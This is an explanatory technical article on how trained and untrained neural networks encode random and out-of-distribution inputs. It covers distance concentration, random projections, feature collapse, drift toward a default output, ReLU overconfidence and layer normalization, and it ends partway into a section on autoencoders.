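# How neural networks encode random and out-of-distribution inputs, and when the encodings mean anything

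## What makes the encoding of a random input meaningful

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights, sums the products, applies a simple non-linear operation, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. An image enters as a list of pixel brightnesses, and a text enters as a list of numbers standing for words or word fragments (tokens). The list that a chosen internal layer produces is the network's encoding, or latent representation, of the input. The layers up to and including that layer form the encoder.

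Encodings are useful for more than producing the network's output. Image search compares pictures by the distance between their encodings, and researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on encodings to find out what a model has computed about its input. These uses depend on the encoding meaning something, which is usually a safe assumption for inputs that resemble the training data. For other inputs, especially random ones such as an image of random pixels, even defining "means something" takes some work.

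### What training fixes and what it leaves open

Autoencoders show the problem in its simplest form. An autoencoder pairs an encoder E with a decoder D, a second network that computes a reconstruction of the input from the encoding. In Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022), in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, the encoder takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which is 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and shrinks it through layers of 128, 64 and 32 numbers to an encoding of between 2 and 19 numbers. The decoder runs through the same sizes in reverse. Training adjusts the weights of both halves to reduce the average reconstruction error over the training images x₁, …, xₙ:

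loss = (1/n) · Σ ‖xᵢ − D(E(xᵢ))‖

Every xᵢ in that sum is a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, but E is defined on all 784-pixel images, including television static. No term in the sum depends on how E encodes the static, so two settings of the weights can give the same loss and encode it quite differently. Training does change the encoding of static, since all inputs share the same weights, but only as a side effect. Even on the digits, the loss depends only on the combination of E and D. If the numbers in the encoding are reordered and the decoder undoes the reordering, the loss stays the same.

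Inductive bias determines how a network behaves away from its training data. Dittadi (2023), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, defines it as any reason to prefer one generalization over another apart from fit to the training examples, such as the architecture or the optimization procedure. For example, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted the function x² on the interval from −3 to 3 with three networks that differed only in their non-linear operation. All three matched the curve almost exactly inside the interval. Outside it, a network with the ReLU operation (which replaces negative numbers with zero) continues in a straight line. If its slope near x = 3 is about 6, it returns about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. The network with the S-shaped sigmoid operation levelled off, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.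 With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, the output at x = 200 was about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

Extrapolation succeeds in some cases. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network recovers |x| essentially without error at any distance from the training interval, because |x| consists of straight pieces and the interval contains its only corner. They state two conditions for success. The architecture must be able to represent the true function, and the data must distinguish that function from the others the architecture can represent. A network fitted to three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth meets only the first condition. When extrapolation fails, the output does not always diverge. In networks with bounded outputs or normalized layers, it tends to drift towards a constant instead.

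The same freedom exists among networks of identical design, where it is usually called *underspecification*. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) describes how medical imaging models with similar validation accuracy can differ substantially on data from elsewhere, even when only the random seed for training differs.

### A scale of unfamiliarity

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) formally defines an input as in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from another source that is absent during training. This yes-or-no distinction groups very different cases together, so a graded scale is more useful here.

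| Input | Example, for a network trained on digit images | What survives of the factors behind the training data |
|---|---|---|
| New sample | A digit by the same group of writers | All of them, with familiar values |
| Structured shift | Printed digits; a known shape in a new colour | All or most, with new values or combinations |
| Corrupted data | A digit under blur or heavy noise | Some, partly overwritten |
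| Random input | Independent random pixels | None |

The order is rough, since a mild blur may disturb a network less than a change of typeface. Performance can also fall unevenly within one level. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), a classifier trained on MNIST still recognized printed versions of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 fairly well but did poorly on the other digits. An input can also be familiar to one part of a system and new to another. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020) separates shifts that are new only to a predictor that uses the encoder's output from shifts that are new to the encoder itself, and only the second kind puts the encoding in doubt.

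Formal work often assumes that familiar and unfamiliar inputs occupy separate regions of the input space. Uniform random pixels violate this assumption because they can produce any image, including a perfect handwritten 7, though the probability is extremely small. For example, digit images have a dark margin, and the chance that 100 given margin pixels all come out below 0.1 is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A detector, a rule that flags unfamiliar inputs, therefore has to distinguish digits from noise by probability.

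### Four tests

A good encoding of a new sample should preserve something like the identity of the digit, but a random image has no identity to preserve, so its encoding has to be judged by a different standard. Four candidates appear in the literature, and an encoding can meet some of them and fail others.

An encoding can be meaningful in the sense that some property of the input can be recovered from it. Dittadi gives a strict version of this criterion, due to Achille and Soatto: an encoding z of an input x is sufficient for a property y if I(z; y) = I(x; y), where I is mutual information, so that z carries as much information about y as x does. In practice, researchers train a probe to predict y from z and measure its accuracy. Success proves that z contains information about y, but a probe may fail only because it is too weak to extract that information.

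The encoding of a random input can be meaningful if the encoder preserves distance, so that close inputs have close encodings and distant inputs have distant ones. This means ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≈ c · ‖x − x′‖, with the same constant c for every pair. The extreme failure is feature collapse, where clearly different inputs have nearly the same encoding. For images of digits, pixel distance shouldn't be preserved exactly, because two 7s with different slants should have similar encodings. Random pixels have no such meaning, so pixel distance is the only obvious distance to preserve.

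One criterion is whether independently trained models encode the same inputs as similar to each other. The loss doesn't determine the order of the numbers in an encoding, so measures of alignment compare the pattern of similarities between inputs rather than the individual numbers.

An encoding is meaningful in one sense if the later layers, or the decoder, turn it into a correct output. For an autoencoder, that means a faithful reconstruction. For a digit classifier given static, no class is correct, so the most one can ask for is an output without false confidence. It also matters whether the later layers depend on a given part of the encoding. *The Objective Decides* (2026) tests this by finding the direction in the encoding that carries a quantity, replacing its value with the value from another input, and running the rest of the network to see whether the output changes. The same direction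 had no effect on the output for one objective but was essential for another.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a toy case in which a label can be recovered from the encoding but has no effect on the model's answer. The label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the encoding is Z itself. The model computes a score of 0 for class 0 and a score of Z − 2 for class 1, and answers with the higher score. The class 1 score is −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the encoding is right every time, so it would not reveal the defect, which is in the last step, from encoding to answer.

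Trained networks show the same split between what can be decoded from an encoding and what the network uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) to close nested brackets correctly. Probes could read the nesting depth from the encodings. On longer or deeper sequences than those in training, they still ranked depths in roughly the right order, though the absolute values were badly off. Deleting the depth directions left accuracy unchanged on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the model's attention to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random connection. However, further interventions found that the depth directions do help to steer the attention. The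 evidence also comes from models with only two layers.

Probes can also miss information that affects a model's output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, swapping certain middle-layer encodings flipped the model's answer even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

Some tests of whether an encoding is meaningful are easy to pass. Two encoders that send every input to the zero vector agree perfectly, but nothing about the input can be recovered from their encodings. An untrained random linear projection nearly preserves the distances among a finite set of points if the encoding has enough dimensions, so a good result on distance alone is no evidence that training has taught a network anything about those inputs. Invertible networks allow the input to be recovered by construction. Normalizing flows are invertible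 networks that also assign each input a probability density. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), the outlines of digits remain visible in the encodings of a flow trained on pictures of clothing, yet the density computed from those encodings fails to identify the digits as out-of-distribution.

### Information about the input, information about the network

An encoding z = E(x; θ) depends on both the input x and the weights θ. If a network with fixed weights encodes many different noise images, the variation in z is information about the input. If the network is instead retrained from different random seeds and encodes the same noise image each time, the variation is information about the network.

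A network can give a crisp, structured response to a noise image without recovering the image, so the two are easy to confuse. Agarwala and colleagues fed their autoencoders ten kinds of random image, each with pixels from a different distribution. When the encoding had enough dimensions, a given autoencoder reconstructed all ten kinds as roughly the same invented character, which resembled a letter or digit but was neither. Changing the seed or encoding size changed the character. Someone could have guessed from the output which autoencoder had made it, but would have learned very little about the noise. Judged by the reconstructions, the autoencoders failed to recover the input, though such responses can be useful for studying the network.

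The natural way to tell whether the encoding of a random input is meaningful is to retrain the model with a different seed and compare the two encodings. A feature that appears in both cannot be an accident of one seed, but it may still come from the training set or architecture that the models share, rather than from the input.

### How far apart two noise images are

Two images made of many independent random pixels are almost always about the same distance apart, unlike random points in two or three dimensions. If each image has 784 pixels, all drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1], the squared difference at each pixel averages 1/6, with variance 7/180. The squared distance is the sum of these differences, so it averages 784/6 ≈ 130.7, with a standard deviation of √(784 × 7/180) ≈ 5.5. The distance itself is about √130.7 ≈ 11.43, which matches the upper bound on the mean distance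 in MathWorld's *Hypercube Line Picking*. Its standard deviation is about 5.5 / (2 × 11.43) ≈ 0.24, or 2% of the distance.

With a single pixel, the average distance is 0.33 and the standard deviation is also about 0.24. As pixels are added, the average distance grows in proportion to the square root of their number while the standard deviation barely changes, so the relative spread shrinks. In *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect*, Peng, Gui and Wu (2024) prove that, for independent, identically distributed coordinates, the gap between the farthest and the nearest point, divided by the distance to the nearest, goes to zero as the dimension grows. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved the original result under much broader conditions in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, and found in experiments that the effect can appear with as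 few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

Noise images have no close neighbours. Among 60,000 of them, as many as there are training digits in MNIST, a normal approximation puts a given image's nearest neighbour at a distance of about 10.5 and its farthest at about 12.4. Which image is nearest is nearly arbitrary, and Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, note that a small amount of added noise is likely to change it. A flat grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, lies only √(784/12) ≈ 8.1 from a typical noise image, which makes it a nearer neighbour than any of the other 59,999. The grey image resembles none of them and is near only because it lies at the centre of the distribution.

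Independently drawn noise images are all nearly the same distance apart, so calling two of them similar means very little. The term is still meaningful for pairs made similar on purpose. Changing every pixel of a noise image by 0.01 gives a copy 0.28 away, which is closer than two independent draws will ever be in practice. Such pairs are a fair test of whether an encoder preserves distance, but independent draws are a poor one, because the ranking of their pairs depends on differences of a few per cent. A small encoding could not reproduce their nearly equal distances anyway, since at most d + 1 points can be exactly equidistant in d dimensions, or three points in two dimensions.

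Distances can still be useful in high dimensions. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues that they are meaningful when they are informative about a ground truth, and that neighbourhoods can reflect that ground truth even when noise dominates the distances. A heavily noised image of a digit has a ground truth, the digit, while an image of independent random pixels has none.

Random images do have properties, however, and the simplest is mean brightness. For a uniform noise image of 784 pixels, it averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so images from this source hardly differ in brightness. In noise from a darker source with a mean of 0.2, each pixel is lower by 0.3 on average. Because these differences are all in the same direction, they add up to a shift of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 along a single line through the input space, while images from the uniform source scatter by only about 0.3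 along that line. An encoder can register a shift that large without special training, as long as its weights do not happen to cancel it. Agarwala and colleagues found this effect in autoencoders that were otherwise erratic. They measured how strongly each network stretches or shrinks small changes around an input, and the averages of those measurements clustered by the mean pixel value of the noise.

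## What a trained network does to a random input

Before training, a network's weights are random, and it treats static and handwritten digits the same way. It also keeps different inputs apart surprisingly well. Training changes this, which explains most of what a trained network does to a random input.

### Random weights roughly preserve distances

Suppose N inputs each pass through a matrix A with d rows, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The random-projection lemma of Johnson and Lindenstrauss says how far this distorts the distances between them. Pick a tolerance ε between 0 and 1 and a failure probability δ, and let

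d ≥ 2 ln(N²/δ) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every pair of inputs x and y satisfies

(1 − ε) · ‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖Ax − Ay‖² ≤ (1 + ε) · ‖x − y‖²

The number of rows needed doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions or the kind of input. For a thousand images, a random matrix with 442 rows is enough to keep all half a million squared distances within 50% of their true values, with 99% probability. The typical error is much smaller. With d rows, the distance between a typical pair changes by about 1/√(2d), or 5% with 200 rows.

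An error of 5% is still large enough to scramble which independent noise images of 784 pixels are nearest neighbours, because the distances between them vary by only about 2%. Reducing the error to 2% would take 1,250 rows, more than the image has pixels. The projection does preserve coarser differences, keeping independent noise images far apart and a slightly altered copy close to its original.

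Real networks also apply a non-linear operation after each matrix. In a wide ReLU layer with random weights and no biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums), two inputs at an angle θ come out at an angle θ′, where

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) · cos θ) / π

Two uniform noise images start about 41° apart. One layer reduces the angle to 38°, and ten layers reduce it to 22°. Pairs that start farther apart stay farther apart, but depth alone brings inputs closer together. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015) proved in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* that deep networks of this kind still embed data in a distance-preserving way. A companion paper, *On the Stability of Deep Networks* (2014), adds that one can therefore stably recover the input from the network's encoding.

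Giryes and colleagues also concluded that random weights treat pairs from the same class differently from pairs from different classes, which would make them a universal classification strategy. *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) disputes this, and the formula above gives reason to doubt it. If the layer keeps the lengths of its inputs, it shrinks distances proportionally more between inputs at wider angles, the pairs a classifier would most need to keep apart. It retains 85% of the squared distance between two inputs at 41°, 68% at 90° and 50% between opposite inputs.

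Encoders with random weights can still be useful. *Decoding Projections From Frozen Random Weights in Autoencoders* (Thomas, Ramani and colleagues) decoded images from an encoder whose weights stayed at their random starting values, across three datasets, six encoding sizes and 28 initializations. The encodings captured the broad structure of the images, and the paper recommends such models as baselines. The baseline matters even more for random inputs, because a trained encoder may well do worse on them than an untrained one.

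### Training narrows what the weights respond to

The gradient for a weight matrix W is Σ δᵢφᵢᵀ, where φᵢ is the encoding that enters the layer for training example i and δᵢ is the error signal from the layers above. Each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of training encodings, so gradient updates don't change how W acts on a direction orthogonal to every training encoding.

MNIST digits have a black margin, and some of its pixels are zero in every training image. In a network fed raw pixel values, the weights attached to those pixels therefore have a gradient of exactly zero. Without weight decay (a small shrinking of all weights at every step), they keep their random starting values throughout training. A noise image has a bright margin, so these random weights affect how the network responds to it. With weight decay, the weights shrink towards zero and the margin pixels stop mattering.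 Two networks trained in different ways can thus be equally accurate on digits but respond quite differently to noise.

Within the directions that the data does cover, training strengthens the ones that help with the task and lets others go. Taken far enough, this produces feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes the opposite property with a two-sided condition on an encoder f:

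K_L · d_I(x₁, x₂) ≤ d_F(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d_I(x₁, x₂)

Here d_I and d_F measure distance between inputs and between encodings, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The upper bound keeps the encoder smooth, so small changes to the input cause only small changes to the encoding. The lower bound keeps it sensitive to differences between inputs, and feature collapse violates this bound. Collapse is most troublesome when an out-of-distribution input lands in a region that training data occupies, because its encoding then looks normal.

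A classifier's training objective rewards some feature collapse. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects this collapse to *neural collapse*, the tendency of trained classifiers to give inputs of the same class similar or identical encodings. This is harmless for two handwritten 7s. But a classifier discards features that don't separate its classes, and a random image may differ from a digit mainly in those features.

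Training the network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it does not reliably prevent feature collapse. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that features which did not help distinguish the classes could collapse completely even with a reconstruction term in the loss. Enforcing the two-sided condition during training reduced the collapse.

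### Drift towards the default output

If a network discards most of a random input, its output has to come from somewhere else. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, published at the ICLR conference in 2024, proposed that it comes from the default output, the best single answer the network could give without seeing the input. For a loss L and training labels y₁, …, y_N it is

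f* = argmin over f of (1/N) · Σ L(f, yᵢ)

For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the default output f* is the class frequencies in the training set, or 10% each for ten equally common classes. With squared error, it is the average label. With a Gaussian likelihood loss, where the network predicts both a value and an uncertainty, it is the average label with a wide spread. The hypothesis is that predictions on high-dimensional inputs tend towards f* as the inputs become less like the training data.

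The initial demonstration used rotated MNIST digits and noisy pictures of cars from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. As rotation or noise increased, the predictions moved closer to the default output. The predicted variance of the Gaussian models went up, which is evidence that the networks were not only producing smaller numbers. In a classifier, smaller numbers would also look like an even spread over classes.

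A broader test covered eight training datasets with image classifiers (ResNet and VGG designs) and DistilBERT, a small language model. The shifts were:

- corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 photographs
- artistic renditions and sketches of ImageNet classes
- art, clip art and ordinary photographs of office and household objects, for a model trained on product pictures
- new subtypes of known categories, in one dataset of living things and one of objects
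- skin images from patients in other countries
- blurred faces, for a model that estimates age
- Amazon reviews by new users

Kang and colleagues measured how far each test set lay from the training data by training a simple classifier to tell the two apart, using encodings from a separate pretrained network. The *OOD score* is the average probability the classifier gave that test inputs came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. The researchers then measured how far the predictions lay from the default output, using KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) or squared error. Across losses, architectures and types of shift, predictions were fairly consistently closer to the default when the OOD score was higher.

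This evidence has gaps for random inputs, because none of the datasets consists of random pixels or random words. The score also stops at 1, so it can't distinguish pure static from sketches that a classifier already separates perfectly. The paper points out that the score can mislead too, because a subset of the training data with one peculiar feature would score high even though the model handles it well. To strengthen the shift in the Amazon data, the paper kept only reviews that the model had misclassified. Misclassified reviews tend to get low-confidence predictions anyway, so that result is weaker evidence.

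### Why the signal shrinks

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by following the input through the layers. The network can be written as f(x) = g(σ(Wφ(x) + b)), where φ(x) is the encoding at some layer, W and b are the next layer's weights and biases, σ is the nonlinearity and g is the rest of the network. After training, the encodings of training inputs and the strong directions of W lie mostly in the same low-dimensional subspace. An unfamiliar input has an encoding that lies partly outside this subspace, so Wφ(x) is small. The bias b is the same for every input, so it makes up a larger share of the sum. Over several layers, the output approaches what the network would compute if the input contributed nothing.

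Suppose a layer's weights respond to only 10 of 784 directions. An isotropic vector (one whose direction is uniformly random) spreads its squared length evenly over all 784 directions, on average. Those 10 directions receive 10/784 = 1.3% of the squared length, so the vector keeps √0.0128 ≈ 11% of its length. Individual draws mostly keep between 8% and 14%. A training encoding with 90% of its squared length in those 10 directions keeps 95% of its length. If both vectors arrive with length 10 and the bias vector has length 2, the training signal has length 9.5, almost five times that of the bias, while the random signal has length 1.1, about half that of the bias.

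Raw pixel noise is less random than this, because three quarters of the squared length of a uniform noise image lies along one direction, overall brightness. If the weights respond to brightness, far more than 11% gets through. Noise images also start out longer. Measured from a black image, a uniform noise image has a length of about 16.2, against about 9.4 for a typical MNIST digit, so the network has to shrink noise more than it shrinks a digit for the noise to end up shorter.

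Kang and colleagues checked each step on a four-layer MNIST network and a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network. In the later layers, ‖Wφ(x)‖² fell steadily as rotation or noise increased, and it fell more in deeper layers. The share of ‖φ(x)‖² inside the main directions of W also fell. When they replaced Wφ(x) with zero near the end of the network, leaving only the constants, the output closely matched the default. The first two trends also appeared in a 50-layer ImageNet network given sketches and renditions. Networks with batch normalization, layer normalization or no normalization behaved similarly. Some detectors for unfamiliar inputs use the shrinking feature norm.

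*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) may explain why the constants add up to the default output. It found that early in training, networks' responses mirror the distribution of labels and do not depend on the input, and it links this phase to the bias terms. On that account, a network learns the default output first, and that output remains when the input contributes nothing.

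Kang and colleagues also prove a version of their argument for a simplified network, with ReLU layers, no biases and two classes, trained by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. Earlier work showed that such training leads towards the smallest weights that still classify every training example by a given margin. In deep and wide networks, these weights are nearly rank one, meaning that each layer responds to essentially one direction. Their theorem bounds the average size of the output on unfamiliar inputs by roughly

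C₀ · (ε + C₂^(−1/L) · √((L+1)/L))

where L is the number of layers, C₀ and C₂ are constants and ε limits how far the encodings extend along that one direction. As printed, the bound is too loose to make the point, since its second term tends to 1 rather than 0 as layers are added. An earlier line of the proof has a tighter expression, with a −1 under the square root, which does go to zero.

The theorem also doesn't establish that unfamiliar inputs miss the favoured direction, which the paper offers as a hypothesis. To analyse the default output, the paper adds a bias to the last layer and shows that it ends up proportional to Σ y_k, the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training points closest to the decision boundary. This approximates the default output if those points have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, which isn't guaranteed.

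### Where the drift fails, and later tests

Adversarial images are one exception that Kang and colleagues report. They altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The simple classifier could distinguish these images from the training data, but predictions on them were further from the default output than predictions on ordinary digits, and their encodings were longer throughout the network. The optimization had probably aligned the inputs with the weights.

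The other exception needed no optimization. The age-estimating model drifted towards its default on blurred faces, as predicted. When the researchers instead added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, the encodings grew longer and the model guessed higher ages. They tentatively suggest that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Noise may therefore create, by accident, the kinds of patterns a network detects, while blur removes them. This exception is more worrying for random inputs, because random pixels are all uneven texture.

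*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) compared language models fine-tuned (given further training) on the same questions, changing only the answers to questions the model found unfamiliar. As test questions became more unfamiliar, the models' answers defaulted to the distribution of answers in those unfamiliar training examples. The default is therefore an average over the unfamiliar examples, not all the training data, and a developer can change it by relabelling those examples.

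### Using the default output for caution

If predictions drift towards a known constant, a designer can choose the loss so that the constant is safe. Kang and colleagues tried this on a task where the model may decline to answer. The model gets 1 point for a correct class, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. If its probability of being right is p, answering has an expected score of p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 80%.

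One model learned to predict the reward of each option and picked the option with the highest prediction. Its default output on CIFAR-10 is the average reward of each option, which is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for any class and 0 for abstaining, so the model abstains when it falls back on this default. A standard classifier falls back on the class frequencies and still predicts a class.

On four image datasets, the two models earned similar rewards on familiar inputs. As the shift increased, the reward-predicting model abstained more often and earned more than the classifier, which almost never abstained. An "oracle" classifier, with the best possible confidence threshold calibrated on the shifted data itself, did better than both. The reward-predicting model's lead over the ordinary classifier was substantial compared with the gap to the oracle.

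The standard classifier was a weak baseline because it had no rule for abstaining. A classifier with an ordinary confidence threshold would also benefit from the drift, since moving toward the class frequencies lowers its confidence. The paper does not claim to have the best method for such tasks, but argues that the choice of loss determines what a model does once its input stops mattering. The approach has the same weakness as the drift, because on inputs like the noisy faces, a reward-predicting model might be drawn away from abstaining.

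### ReLU networks continue in straight lines

Earlier work reached almost the opposite conclusion. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident about almost any input if you multiply that input by a large enough number.

The argument starts from the shape of the function. A ReLU unit is linear on each side of its threshold, so the whole network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its class scores are f(z) = Vz + a for a fixed matrix V and vector a. The regions are convex. Now take an input x and follow the points αx as α grows. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so from some α onwards the line stays in one of them. From there the scores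 are αVx + a. The gap between the top two scores grows in proportion to α, and the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities through

p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_r)

sends the winning class's probability to 1. If the gap for two classes is 0.5 at α = 1 and simply scales, the winner has a probability of 62% at first and 99.3% at α = 10.

The proof needs V to have no two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain in a normally trained network. Dividing the scores by a fixed "temperature", a common way to reduce classifiers' overconfidence, does not change the limit. Hein and colleagues contrast this result with radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of terms of the form e^(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²) centred on the training points xₗ. Far from every training point, all the terms approach zero, so the class probabilities become nearly equal.

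Hein and colleagues show that networks eventually become linear, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how soon this happens in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. They proved that the output of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. In experiments with ordinary networks, the output became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range, where a straight line explained more than 99% of its variation. The networks therefore failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions beyond that range.

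Networks extrapolated linear functions more accurately, provided that the training data covered all directions around the origin. If one input coordinate was constant in training, or always had the same sign, the extrapolation error was much larger. Digit images whose margins are always black don't meet that condition. A noise image with a bright margin lies in directions that the training set never covered, so a ReLU network's linear extrapolation there may be wrong even if the true function is linear.

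### Which behaviour to expect from noise

Hein and colleagues also measured confidence directly on noise images, which is a useful test of the drift hypothesis. Half of the images were uniform noise and half were training images with their pixels shuffled, all slightly blurred and stretched to full contrast. The table adds a last column with the confidence a classifier would have if it gave exactly its default output. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

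| Training set | Confidence on its own test images | Confidence on noise | Confidence of the default output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

Confidence was lower on noise in all four cases, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but still far from the default. The CIFAR-10 classifier was more confident about noise than about any of the four sets of real photographs it had not seen in training. For plain noise images, the drift toward the default is a tendency, often a weak one. It is also easy to undo. When each pixel of a noise image could change by up to 0.3, a search for the most confidently classified variant gave an average confidence of 1.00 on all four datasets, and the images still looked like noise.

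The two lines of work conflict largely because they make inputs unfamiliar in different ways. Rotating or corrupting an image turns its encoding away from the directions that the weights respond to, which shrinks the signal. Multiplying an image by α keeps its direction the same and enlarges whatever signal remains. In the example above, the random vector's signal was about half the size of the bias, but multiplying the vector by 10 makes the signal almost six times as large as the bias.

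Pixel values stop at 1, so valid images can't be scaled without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't apply directly to such images. But uniform noise needed only small scaling factors to reach 99.9% confidence, with a median α of 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. When the researchers clipped the scaled images to the valid range, more than 98% still got a confidence above 95%. The clipped images are no longer ordinary noise, though. At α = 28, clipping sets about 96% of the pixel values to the maximum, so the SVHN classifier was confident about nearly blank white images.

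Normalization weakens the scaling argument. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all of them doesn't change the result. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the output, averaged over random initializations, bounded over all inputs. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In small experiments, ordinary ReLU networks continued the local trend beyond the edge of the training data, while the outputs of networks with one normalization layer levelled off.

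Layer normalization helped networks predict a structural property of proteins larger than any in training. Networks with it explained about 50% of the variance, compared with 31% for the same network without it, though they performed almost equally well on familiar proteins. A bounded output can still be wrong, and the bound need not be near the default. The guarantee also depends on the training process, since Ziomek and colleagues show that a network with layer normalization can have weights that reach the same minimal training loss but produce unbounded outputs. Normalization does not explain the drift, because Kang and colleagues also saw it in networks without normalization.

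Ziomek and colleagues attribute the drift to input dimension instead. In their theory, a trained wide network predicts by weighting the training labels according to a similarity function between the new input and each training input. When inputs have very many dimensions and moderate size, this function is almost constant, so every new input gets about the same prediction. They also note that their proof of growth in networks without normalization relies on training inputs that all point in broadly similar directions, but most pairs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The claim about perpendicular pairs seems to depend on preprocessing. Raw pixel values are never negative, so images that share bright pixels point in somewhat similar directions, and pairs become nearly perpendicular only after one subtracts the average.

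High-dimensional inputs are not required either. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 small networks with GELU activations on the one-dimensional function x², and the outputs of 14 diverged on both sides of the training range. In the other network, every input weight was positive, so all units switched off on the left and the output returned to the bias, much as in Kang and colleagues' mechanism.

The type of output also matters. A classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1, but they can still be overconfident. In Hein and colleagues' theorem, all the probability goes to one class, while the default output is near the middle of the range. Rocha and colleagues regard both runaway values and drift toward the default output as failures to compute the true function exactly. They consider the drift more dangerous in some ways, because a plausible average is less likely to raise suspicion than a runaway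 value.

### Layers that stop changing the encoding

Comparing the layers of a single network with each other can also reveal trouble. *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys* (Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues, 2023) does this for convolutional networks that use 256-by-256-pixel maps of a simulated universe to estimate its matter density and how strongly the matter clumps together. The maps come from two simulation programs, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, which model the same physics differently.

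The study compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For 50 maps, CKA computes a 50 by 50 table of similarities between the maps' encodings at each layer, centres each table, and measures how closely the tables of two layers match. A CKA of 1 means that the two layers have the same pattern of similarities between maps, even if their encodings differ in overall scale.

A network trained on gas temperature maps from the program IllustrisTNG had R² scores of 0.99 for density and 0.98 for clumping on new maps from the same program. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.) On maps from SIMBA, the scores fell to 0.16 and −10.61, and the encodings changed little across many of the network's layers. A network trained on total matter maps from SIMBA kept its scores of 0.99 and 0.98 on IllustrisTNG maps, and the encodings in its early and late layers remained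 different.

This compares only one failure with one success, and according to the paper, the shift in the successful case seems to have been smaller. It also concerns a structured shift, so whether random inputs do the same is an open question. The shrinking of encodings can't be the direct cause, because CKA ignores overall size. One possible cause is that the unfamiliar maps differ from each other mainly along a single direction, such as overall temperature, which every layer passes on. Two layers whose encodings vary only along one such direction have a CKA of 1, whatever else they compute.

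The failing network did not fall back on its default output either, even though it had high-dimensional inputs and batch normalization, conditions under which Kang and colleagues had found the drift toward that output. Its R² of −10.61 on clumping means that its squared error was 11.6 times that of a model that always gave the average value, so its typical error was about 3.4 standard deviations.

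## Autoencoders given random images

A trained autoencoder given a random image outputs another image, so you can see what the network replaces the input with, whereas a classifier outputs only a few probabilities. The decoder produces this image from the encoding alone, which is the output of the network's narrowest layer, the bottleneck.

### What a decoder can draw

In the small MNIST networks that Agarwala and colleagues trained, the decoder's last layer computes

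output = tanh(h₁a₁ + h₂a₂ + … + h₁₂₈a₁₂₈ + b)

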